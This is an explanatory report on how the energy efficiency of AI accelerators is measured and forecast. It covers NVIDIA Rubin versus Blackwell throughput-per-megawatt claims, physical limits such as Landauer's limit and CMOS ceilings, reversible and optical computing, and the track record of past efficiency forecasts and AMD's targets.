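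The factor of 5.9 for accelerators looks less remarkable given the hardware's age. The accelerator for 2023 was NVIDIA's Quadro RTX 6000, whose datasheet dates from March 2019, and the one for 2025 was Apple's M4 Max, which dates from 2024. If the 5.9 compares these two devices, the gain took more than five years of hardware development. The doubling time is then about two years, similar to the rates from datasheets, rather than the six months implied by a 5.9-fold gain in 16 months.

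Accuracy per watt, the measure in the study's title, rose only 5.3-fold in two years. Unlike FLOP/s, accuracy does not include time, so accuracy per watt is not the same as accuracy per joule. If two equally accurate devices both draw 100 watts, but one answers in 5 seconds and the other in 10, they have the same accuracy per watt, even though the slower one uses twice as much energy per answer. Accelerators contributed a factor of only 1.7 to the gain in accuracy per watt. The ratio of 5.9 to 1.7 implies that the newer hardware answered about 3.5 times as fast. Energy per answer is more relevant to an electricity bill, and power to keeping a laptop from overheating.

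Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the same models on different hardware, which removes the effect of better models. NVIDIA's B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max. Each device handled one question at a time in these tests, whereas a data centre normally handles many at once to reduce memory reads. When the researchers had datacentre chips answer 64 questions together, correct answers per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. How an operator runs a chip can therefore affect its efficiency more than the chip's generation does.

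These are real measurements, but they cover only the accelerator, not the rest of the computer. Software power readings can also be wrong by 10% to 15%, which is too little to matter in an 18-fold comparison.

### Throughput per megawatt

NVIDIA now advertises throughput per megawatt for its datacentre hardware. Throughput is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a system processes or writes each second. One token per second per megawatt equals one token per million joules.

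NVIDIA's claims for its Rubin generation concern the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. The comparable racks from the previous generation, Blackwell, are the GB200 NVL72 and the newer GB300 NVL72. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* puts Rubin's throughput per megawatt at up to 10 times Blackwell's for Kimi K2, a large language model. In August 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) raised NVIDIA's claim to up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, but for a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, working as a coding agent that carries out a programming task in many steps.

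These gains are far larger than the increase in rated speed per watt. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, puts Rubin's rated speed in dense FP4 and FP8 at about 3.5 times the GB200's. But Rubin also draws more power, so its rated speed per watt is only 1.5 to 1.9 times as high, based on unofficial power figures.

In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared early Rubin results with their own measurements of Blackwell systems. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, produced the Rubin results by testing a pre-production rack with an older model, DeepSeek R1. The table shows these comparisons beside NVIDIA's claims.

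| Source | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Compared with | Rubin's throughput per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Kimi K2 | – | Blackwell | up to 10 times |
| Ibarra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 150 | GB200 with 2025 software | about 10 times |
| Ibarra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | up to 100 | GB300, July 2026 | about 2 times |
| Ibarra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 200 | GB300, July 2026 | about 4 times |
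| Ibarra and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 300 | GB300, July 2026 | 5.4 times |
| Koparkar | DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | GB300 | up to 30 times |

Energy use per token depends heavily on response speed, the number of tokens each user receives per second. Serving more users at once uses less energy per token but slows the response to each user. At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about 96,000 tokens per second per megawatt, using about 10 joules per token. At 350, it produced about 71,000, using about 14 joules per token.

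Every system has a maximum response speed, and its throughput falls steeply as it approaches that limit. Comparing systems at a speed the older one can barely reach therefore gives a very large ratio. At 350 tokens per second, no ratio could be calculated because neither Blackwell system could serve this workload at all. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the ratio of 5.4 at 300 tokens per second to the GB300 reaching its limit, not to any further gain by Rubin. NVIDIA's larger claim also depends on response speed. In slides that ServeTheHome reproduced, NVIDIA puts Rubin's advantage over the GB300 at 10 times, rising to 30 times as responses become faster.

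CoreWeave's results show a tenfold advantage for Rubin because they compare it with a GB200 running software from 2025. Rubin's advantage over a GB300 measured in July 2026 was somewhere between 2 and 4 times at the same response speed. It was smaller partly because the GB300 has a newer version of the Blackwell chip and partly because the software had improved. The early baseline is defensible because Rubin's software is also new and will probably improve, but anyone choosing between the two systems today would compare them as they now run.

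Results also vary with the AI model. NVIDIA's published figures for the GB300's advantage over Hopper, the generation of the H100, range from 10 to 50 times. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives up to 25 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 20 times for GLM5.1, but only 10 times for Kimi K2.6. Elsewhere, NVIDIA gives up to 50 times for DeepSeek R1 and up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro when it is used as a coding agent. NVIDIA itself warns that any single number is incomplete.

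Koparkar's figure comes from AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. A coding agent accumulates text as it works, so the model may have to take hundreds of thousands of tokens into account at each step. CoreWeave's test used only about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Ibarra and colleagues expected long sessions to favour Rubin because it has more memory and can read it faster. Rubin may well have a larger advantage for coding agents than for short conversations, but NVIDIA made the AgentX measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them when Koparkar published the figure.

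Companies also count power in different ways. CoreWeave divided output tokens by the power of all the GPUs, including those that only process the input. SemiAnalysis usually counts only the GPUs that generate the output, so Ibarra and colleagues had to convert the figures before comparing them. They also assumed the same cooling overhead for both generations, because most data centres must house many kinds of equipment. NVIDIA expects a PUE of 1.1 for Rubin and about 1.25 for Blackwell. That difference alone would raise Rubin's throughput per megawatt by 14%.

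A megawatt of provisioned capacity also differs from a megawatt of consumption. Koparkar mentions power management that lets an operator install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget. This raises throughput per megawatt of capacity but does not necessarily reduce the energy used per token.

### Revenue per gigawatt

SemiAnalysis later used AgentX to estimate an operator's earnings. According to Asianet Newsable, it concluded that Rubin would bring in about 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 configuration, far less than a 10- or 30-fold advantage. But in the same analysis, Rubin delivered up to 67 times as much throughput per dollar of total cost at 170 tokens per second.

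Such figures can all be correct, because an operator doesn't have to run both systems at the same response speed. Suppose an old system produces 100 tokens per million joules at a slow setting and 5 at a fast one, while a new system produces 140 at the slow setting and 100 at the fast one. At the fast setting, the new system is 20 times as efficient. But if every token sells for the same price, both operators will choose the slow setting, and the new system's operator will earn only 40% more for the same energy. If fast tokens sell for twice as much, only the new system's operator will switch to the fast setting, and will then earn twice as much as the old system's operator.

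SemiAnalysis used the strongest GB300 configuration for comparison, which suggests that its 39% figure also compares each system at its own best setting. Revenue also depends on assumptions about prices and demand that are unrelated to energy, so neither the 39% nor the 30-times figure measures Rubin's energy efficiency. Asianet Newsable reports that Rubin could more than double the profit per gigawatt on some agent workloads, but doesn't reconcile this with the 42%. Different prices or Blackwell configurations could explain the gap.

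Independent tests with fixed rules would settle some of these questions. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 led in performance on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that includes agent workloads, but a performance lead doesn't establish how much energy the system uses per token.

The twofold gain over the GB300 at up to 100 tokens per second per user is the most useful Rubin figure for estimating a trend, because it compares the two systems on the same model and at the same response speed, well below the older system's limit. The GB300's GPU dates from 2025, so this would be a doubling in about a year, faster than any of the fitted datasheet trends. But the figure comes from one company's tests of a pre-production rack, and a single generation can be far from typical, as the uneven gains of Google's TPUs show.

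## Physical limits on energy per operation

Conventional computers need a minimum amount of energy for each operation, so their performance per watt can't keep doubling forever. Estimates of how much further AI chips can improve range from about a hundredfold to several millionfold, depending on which uses of energy they include.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure, the bit can be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case. Halving the number of possible states lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must absorb enough heat to make up the difference:

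E = kT ln 2

At a temperature T of 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

The H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation in dense FP16, 250 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. But a floating-point operation involves many bits, so *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) treats such comparisons as only qualitative. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly corrects for this. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Allowing 10 bits per operation gives a maximum of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 3 million times the 10^13 that Forethought assumes for current chips.

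The gap is even larger for bigger units of work. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that current hardware uses 10^19 to 10^20 times the thermodynamic minimum energy per language model token, mainly because generating each token takes about a trillion operations.

The next table compares several energy values with Landauer's limit. Most come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

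| Process | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Switching a logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| FP16 operation, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 210 million |
| FP16 operation, whole H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 250 million |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

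Engineers can't close most of this gap by making transistors better, for two reasons. The first is reliability. A transistor holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can push the bit over it with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. At Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, that probability is one half, and the bit is useless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If each transistor has one chance to fail in every clock cycle, limiting the whole chip to one error a year requires a barrier about 90 times Landauer's limit.

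The second reason is that moving bits takes energy. Sending a signal means charging a wire, and the energy required is proportional to the wire's length and the square of the voltage, neither of which appears in Landauer's formula.

### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical ceiling for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all digital chips. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

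energy per operation = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch during each operation. The model assumes that each of these transistors charges one wire of average length L and capacitance C per metre, at supply voltage V. The table gives the ranges that Ho and colleagues consider possible for a chip designed for maximum efficiency.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
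|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | Circuits for multiplying 4-bit numbers |
| Wire capacitance, C | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | Between a tenth of today's value and today's value |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
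| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

The range for N is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at once, which gives the minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 is the result if control circuits and other overheads increase the number of transistors tenfold and all of them switch at once. Ho and colleagues found a roughly tenfold overhead in the H100.

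Voltage has the largest effect on wire energy, which increases 36-fold from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but leakage, which also ended Dennard scaling, makes such low voltages wasteful. Ho and colleagues cite studies that found the lowest total energy at around 0.2 volts, and another that argued practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

Switching and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules when every quantity is at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. Earlier estimates of the limit mostly neglected the wires. Leakage is negligible in the model if future transistors leak as little as today's best designs.

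Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. They assumed energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule in 16-bit formats, 207 times the H100's rating. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's rating.

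(The paper contains two slips. It gives kT as Landauer's limit, without the factor ln 2, and its highest efficiency for wires alone should be 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule by its own inputs, ten times the printed figure. Neither should change the main estimate much, because the simulation draws directly from the ranges above.)

### What the estimate leaves out

The factor of 207 depends heavily on the conversion between number formats. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the 16-bit ceiling would be four times higher, and the H100 would be about 830 times below it. NVIDIA's B200 is about 130 times below the ceiling in FP16 but about 520 times below it in FP4, because it does only four times as many operations per joule in FP4 as in FP16, rather than the 16 times assumed in the model. A usable format shorter than four bits would raise the ceiling again.

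The model also leaves out most of the energy used by memory. It treats all of a chip's wiring like the short wires inside an arithmetic circuit, but reading a single bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules. Suppose a chip reached the model's ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic but still used today's DRAM, and used every number 1,000 times after reading it. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total, which counts as two operations, would then take 0.04 picojoules for memory. That is 0.02 picojoules per operation, almost 100 times the energy of the arithmetic. The chip could perform at most 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, between five and six times the B200's FP4 rating. Most of the improvement the model allows is therefore out of reach unless memory improves too.

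Later work has mostly used the estimate without testing it. Forethought adopts the factor of 200 for conventional chips and then adds the much larger gap to Landauer's limit, so its figure isn't independent support for the estimate. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) implies less room for improvement in CMOS. It assigns the range from 1 to 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation to technologies beyond digital CMOS, whereas Ho and colleagues' ceiling would let CMOS reach 3.4 femtojoules in 16-bit formats.

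Ho and colleagues call their model a first pass. Its main advantage over earlier estimates is that it states its uncertainty. A 2005 paper they mention put the maximum for the technology of the time at about 10 GFLOP per joule in 64-bit arithmetic. The leading system on the Green500 now achieves 73 GFLOP per joule, but with much newer technology. Since the 2005 estimate had no error range, it is hard to judge whether it was wrong.

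### Converting a ceiling into years

If performance per watt grows at a constant rate, the time left before it reaches a ceiling is:

years = log₂(remaining factor) × doubling time

A remaining 100-fold improvement would take about 6.6 doublings, which is about 13 years if each doubling takes two years and about 20 if each takes three.

| Remaining factor | Doublings | Years at 1.6 years each | Years at 2 years each | Years at 3 years each |
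|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 207 | 7.7 | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 million | 21.5 | 34 | 43 | 65 |

The factor of 207 is relative to the H100, which dates from 2022. Chips would reach the ceiling in about 2037 if performance per watt doubles every two years, or in 2045 if it doubles every three. The date depends on the logarithm of the factor, so even large errors in the ceiling have a limited effect on it. The factors of 40 and 1,000 differ by 25 times, but the dates they imply are only nine years apart at two years per doubling. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters almost as much, since increasing the doubling time from two years to three delays the date by eight years.

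### Why progress may slow well before the ceiling

The calculation assumes that chips improve at a constant rate until they reach the physical limit, but progress could become harder with each step. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, a hundredfold gain takes about 24 years instead of 13. Forethought also expects that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physics does. Computing efficiency began improving more slowly after 2000, when computers were still far from any fundamental limit.

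Existing plans for chip manufacturing also fall well short of what the model requires. At the middle of the ranges that Ho and colleagues use, the energy to charge one wire is roughly 1/130 of what it is today. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which they cite, projects that transistor gate spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and that voltage will fall to about 0.6 volts, with no change in wire capacitance. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, these improvements reduce the energy per wire by a factor of only 1.7 in 15 years. Any further gain would have to come from designs that need fewer switches and shorter wires for each operation.

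Buyers may not want the most efficient chip possible. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, while running it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 in electricity. If a designer lowered the voltage so that the chip ran at half the speed on a quarter of the power, a buyer would need two chips to do the same work, and would spend another $30,000 to save $1,500. Efficiency is worth more when a data centre can't get a larger power supply, but savings on electricity alone would rarely justify the slower chip.

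### Reversible computing

The ceiling applies only to digital chips that keep memory and logic separate and turn their switching energy into heat. Reversible computing avoids the last condition. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. Landauer thought this impractical because the records of past steps would fill the memory. As Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts, his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The computer runs a calculation forward, copies the result, and runs the calculation backward to clear its memory.

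Present-day chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit, so the practical benefit of reversible logic is that it lets a circuit recover energy it would otherwise lose as heat. In an ordinary circuit, the voltage changes abruptly and the energy stored in each transistor and wire becomes heat. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually and can return most of that energy to the power supply, but only if it also reverses its logical steps. According to *RENESIS* (2026), the energy such a circuit uses per operation falls roughly in proportion to its speed. A circuit that uses a tenth of the energy per operation would therefore run at about a tenth of the speed, and matching the original throughput would take about ten times as many circuits.

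Running calculations backward also adds work. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) analysed a computer that can store only a few intermediate results. Each extra result it can store doubles the longest calculation it can complete without erasing anything, but almost triples the number of steps it must run. With room for 11 results, Bennett's method takes 59,049 steps to complete a 1,024-step calculation, or about 58 steps for each useful one.

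Thumann and Soloveichik proved that the best schedule for a long calculation follows a block of reversible steps with one erasure. If an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible move and the computer can store four results, this schedule uses 53% less energy than erasing after every step. If an erasure uses no more energy than a reversible move, reversing the calculation saves no energy.

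The most relevant measurement comes from Ice River, a test chip made by the London company Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, citing EE Times, reports that conventional circuits used 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much for an adder. The adder is the better guide to computation, and its result agrees with the 30% saving.

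A 1.41-fold gain is half a doubling, or about a year of progress at Rahman's rate. Vaire made the chip with an old 22-nanometre process and used only simple, unoptimised logic, according to co-founder Hannah Earley in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*. eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* reports that the company aims to build an AI chip approaching 4,000 times the efficiency of conventional ones, but that projection is far beyond anything Vaire has measured.

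DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen earlier programmes that built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a design large enough to sell. He blames the inductor, which stores the returned energy between cycles. It has to handle nearly as much power as the original chip consumed, so even small losses in it cancel much of the saving. He proposes superconducting inductors, which have no electrical resistance. In his model, one layer is enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but converting a B200 would take hundreds of layers.

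### Superconducting circuits and cooling

Superconducting circuits must be kept very cold, which takes energy. To move one joule of heat from a cold chip to a warm room, even an ideal refrigerator needs (T_room − T_chip) / T_chip joules of work, and real refrigerators need more. With the room at 300 kelvin, the ideal minimum is 74 joules for a chip at 4 kelvin, a common temperature for superconducting electronics, and 2.9 joules for a chip at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

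A chip at 4 kelvin that used 100 times less energy than an ordinary one would therefore save at most 25% once cooling is included. DeBenedictis mentions that DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme to improve the performance per watt of CMOS chips 25-fold at 77 kelvin. If that target excludes cooling, an ideal refrigerator would reduce the gain to about sixfold. Cooling is less of an objection for chips that control quantum computers, because they have to operate near very cold hardware anyway.

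### Analogue and optical computing

Analogue in-memory chips reduce the energy spent moving data. They store a network's parameters as the electrical conductances of memory cells in a grid. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, each cell's current equals its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid therefore multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers without moving the parameters. Optical chips do similar arithmetic with the brightness or phase of light.

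Both kinds of chip usually have to convert digital numbers into analogue signals and the results back again. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) assumes that conversion to digital form takes 15 femtojoules per step at a billion samples a second. The number of steps, and therefore the energy, doubles with each extra bit of precision. An 8-bit result takes 256 steps and 3.8 picojoules, about as much energy as 25 digital FP16 operations. If the grid adds up 128 products before each conversion, that energy is shared among 256 operations, or 0.015 picojoules each. A larger grid reduces the energy per operation further.

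*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that converters dominate the power consumption of many analogue systems, which can therefore use more energy per operation than digital ones. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) finds the same problem in a design that does most of its computation with light.

Published efficiencies for optical chips therefore depend greatly on which parts they include.

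| Chip | Trillion operations per joule | Power counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | 0.8 | Electrical and optical |
| PACE, with lasers | 2.4 | Includes lasers, but perhaps not the whole system |
| PACE, without lasers | 4.2 | Excludes lasers |
| Optical reservoir computer | 230 | Processing unit only |
| H100, dense FP16 | 1.4 | Rated power of the GPU |
| H100, dense FP8 | 2.8 | Rated power of the GPU |

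The figure for Lightmatter, which develops optical chips, is based on Physics World's report that its processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. This is about the same efficiency as NVIDIA's A100, from 2020. Lightmatter's processor can run standard image and language networks, so it is a more useful comparison than a chip that performs a single laboratory task.

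The two figures for PACE, an optical accelerator, come from *Metadevices that compute* (2026), a review that warns against comparing such chips directly because their precision, tasks and definitions of an operation differ. The highest figure in the table is the least informative because its source, *Scalable photonic reservoir computing for parallel machine learning tasks*, counts only the 87 milliwatts that the processing unit uses, but lists the result beside devices whose figures include more of the system.

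Weak baselines can also make optical chips look better. *What is next for LLMs?* concludes that the best optical systems are already orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than electronic ones. Its comparison rates an NVIDIA GPU at 0.63 trillion operations per joule, less than the A100 achieves in FP16. *LightMat-HP* (2026) counts the energy used by lasers, converters and control circuits, and reports 0.039 trillion operations per joule for a combined optical and electronic system, about the same as a consumer graphics card. The system's efficiency was 32 times lower for small matrices, because the fixed energy use of these components was spread over fewer operations.

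For training large models, "Predictive first-principles simulations" still favours GPUs and TPUs because of their throughput and software. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presents the company's optical processor as a look at future technology and describes the company's current work as connecting chips with light.

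## Forecasting performance per watt, and how earlier forecasts fared

If performance per watt keeps growing at one of the rates researchers have measured, AI chips in 2030 will be about three to six times as efficient as in 2026. Growth of 34% a year, which Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers, gives a 3.2-fold gain over four years. The 40% that Rahman found for leading chips gives a 3.8-fold gain, and the 55% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's fastest GPUs gives a 5.8-fold gain.

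### How uncertain the 2030 figure is

Even if one of these rates is right on average, progress will vary from year to year. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift, the forecast error after τ years has a variance of K²·(τ + τ²/m), where K is the volatility of yearly progress and m is the number of yearly changes on record. Counting from the arrival of tensor cores in 2017, m is 9 for a forecast made in 2026.

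K is harder to choose. Google's five TPUs imply about 0.33 in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's GPUs from the V100 to the B200 imply only 0.07, but adding Rubin raises this to about 0.23. Farmer and Lafond's relation between the speed and volatility of progress suggests roughly 0.26 for something that improves by 40% a year. The table uses 0.25, with 0.15, the value for solar modules, as a less volatile alternative. The ranges extend one standard deviation in each direction, so the outcome should fall inside them about two-thirds of the time.

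| Annual growth | Gain from 2026 to 2030 | Range if K = 0.15 | Range if K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 3.2 times | 2.2 to 4.6 | 1.8 to 5.9 |
| 40% | 3.8 times | 2.7 to 5.5 | 2.1 to 7.0 |
| 55% | 5.8 times | 4.0 to 8.3 | 3.2 to 10.5 |

With K at 0.25, random variation contributes more to the spread than the choice of growth rate. The highest of the three central forecasts is 1.8 times the lowest, while the top of each range is 3.3 times the bottom. The choice of rate would matter more only if K were below about 0.12. Adding the slowest and fastest rates fitted to datasheets, 26% for ordinary FP32 and 65% for NVIDIA's sparse ratings, widens the gap between central forecasts to a factor of 2.9, almost as large as the random spread. A forecaster can remove that gap, but not the random variation, by stating which chips, number format and power figure the forecast covers.

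These ranges are probably too narrow. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, and allowing for that widens the range for 40% growth to between 1.6 and 9 times. The formula also assumes a constant underlying rate. In dense FP16, where NVIDIA's GPUs have not improved since 2024, even the 34% rate may be too optimistic.

Some papers on AI progress assume a rate instead of estimating one. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) calculates how quickly training loss would fall if efficiency doubled between 0 and 3 times a year. At half a doubling a year, the loss takes about 20 years to fall to 68% of its starting value. At two doublings a year, it takes well under ten. The chip trends above amount to only 0.4 to 0.6 doublings a year. Lu's broader measure of efficiency could rise faster, but the paper does not measure its rate. In the later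 paper on efficiency doublings, Lu converts two published estimates into the same unit. The efficiency of training an image-recognition network to a fixed standard doubled 0.75 times a year, and the price of running a language model of a given quality halved 4.1 times a year. Lu warns that the two are not directly comparable. Neither paper is evidence for a particular rate of progress in chips.

### What earlier forecasters expected

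Koomey's law failed as a forecast for ordinary computers after 2000, and it would also have been a poor forecast for AI chips. A doubling every 1.57 years implies a 14-fold gain in six years, but dense FP16 performance per watt rose less than threefold from the A100 of 2020 to the Rubin of 2026.

FP16 performance understates recent progress because NVIDIA now favours shorter number formats. A fairer measure is the bit-operation, which Epoch AI uses to compare chip prices. It multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. By this measure, performance per watt rose five- to sixfold between the A100 and Rubin, depending on which unofficial figure for Rubin's power is right. That is still less than half the increase Koomey's law implies.

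The chip industry's own roadmaps have also been too optimistic. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which succeeded the ITRS, once projected a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern) of 8 nanometres in 2028. A later edition moved the date to 2033. The 2022 edition, which Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* quotes, forecast that this kind of shrinking would level off around 2028.

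A five-year delay could mean that shrinking features has become harder, or that engineers found easier ways to improve chips. For example, chipmakers can now deliver power through the back of the chip, which frees space on the front without making any feature smaller. Either way, AI chips kept improving despite the delay. A roadmap for one component is a poor forecast for the whole product when designers can improve the product in other ways.

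Optimists about transistors have fared no better so far. Epoch AI cites a 2021 argument by Veedrac that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on whether chipmakers could stack circuits in three dimensions. Four years later, TSMC's 3-nanometre process had made the densest chips only about 35% denser. On-chip memory was shrinking even more slowly, with a gain of less than 20% expected from the next process. This doesn't refute Veedrac's argument, which concerned what was possible and set no date, but it shows that a large potential gain is a poor guide to progress over the next few years.

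In 2022, Epoch AI estimated when GPU speed would reach its limits. It modelled the speed of 1,948 GPUs from their transistor size and number of cores, then extended both trends to their limits. It assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core would still need a minimum number of transistors (no GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000 per core). Across 1,000 simulations with different limits and trends, the median date was 2030 for reaching the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on transistors per core. Epoch AI projected that FP32 speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

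It is too early to say whether the projection is right. The H100, released the same year, achieves 0.67 × 10^14 FLOP/s in ordinary FP32, already close to the bottom of the projected range for the final plateau. But Epoch AI left tensor cores out of the model. In dense FP16 on its tensor cores, the H100 achieves almost 10^15 FLOP/s, the top of that range. The projection could therefore be correct and still miss most of the progress that AI developers care about. Epoch AI also did not model heat directly, so the projection does not include a forecast of performance per watt.

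Intel, quoted on the same page, forecast that chips would reach 10^15 FLOP/s around 2030. NVIDIA's B200 passed that in 2024 if tensor-core FP16 counts, but the H100 was at 7% of the target if only ordinary FP32 does.

A forecast of efficiency itself also can't be scored without choosing what counts as an operation, which it left undefined. In late 2021, one forecaster gave a 65% chance that standard GPUs and TPUs would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. In FP16, the best NVIDIA GPU does 2.9 times as many operations per joule as the A100, which does 0.78 trillion, so progress is far behind the forecast. However, Rubin's FP8 rating is 10 to 12 times the A100's FP16 rating, and by that comparison the forecast came true two years early. Measured in bit-operations, the gain would reach about 8- to 12-fold by 2028 at the recent pace,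 so the forecaster's rate may have been about right.

Even a short-term forecast for a single product can be wrong. In April 2025, Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that Rubin would reach 6,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, but NVIDIA now rates it at 4,000. The H100 runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16. Applying that ratio to Dean's forecast would have given 12,000 TFLOP/s for FP8, below the actual rating of 17,500.

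### AMD's targets

AMD has set itself three public efficiency goals. They are targets for the company's own products, and each one defines efficiency differently.

| | Goal for 2020 | Goal for 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 2014 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Target | 25 times | 30 times | 20 times |
| Growth required | 71% a year | 97% a year | 65% a year |
| Product | Laptop processor | Server with four GPUs | Rack of AI servers |
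| Performance | Two benchmarks, one for the CPU and one for graphics | Matrix arithmetic for AI and scientific computing | Index of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth |
| Energy | Typical yearly use | Rated power, adjusted for idle time and cooling | Estimated power of the rack |
| Result | 31.7 times | 37.9 times | 4.0 times by 2026, partly modelled |

For the 2020 goal, AMD (2020) reported that its laptop processors had become five times as fast while using 84% less energy in typical use. Together these make the processors about 31 times as efficient (5 ÷ 0.16), with the energy saving contributing more than the gain in speed. Like other typical-use figures, this result is a poor guide to the efficiency of AI chips under heavy load.

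AMD's efficiency gain over six years was about twice the 16-fold gain that Koomey and Naffziger projected for typical use. AMD also said it had beaten Koomey's law by a factor of two, since doubling every 1.57 years gives only a 14.1-fold gain in six years. The projection for typical use is a better comparison because the 1.57-year rate was for full load and ended around 2000.

Progress toward the 2020 goal was also uneven. According to AnandTech's *AMD Succeeds in its 25x20 Goal*, the last generation alone brought a 2.9-fold improvement. AMD had therefore achieved only about an 11-fold improvement by 2019. Extending the average rate of those five years would have given an 18-fold improvement in 2020, short of the goal.

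AMD (2021) based the 2025 goal on tests of matrix multiplication, which are closer to real work than a datasheet's peak speed, but it started from a low base. AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* lists the MI50, a 2018 GPU without special circuits for matrix arithmetic, as the baseline for 2020. The next system on the list had such circuits and scored 3.9 times the baseline. From there, the score rose 9.7-fold in four years, or 76% a year, compared with 107% a year over the whole period. AMD was also catching up with a competitor, NVIDIA, which the industry as a whole cannot do, so AMD's rate does not carry over to AI chips in general.

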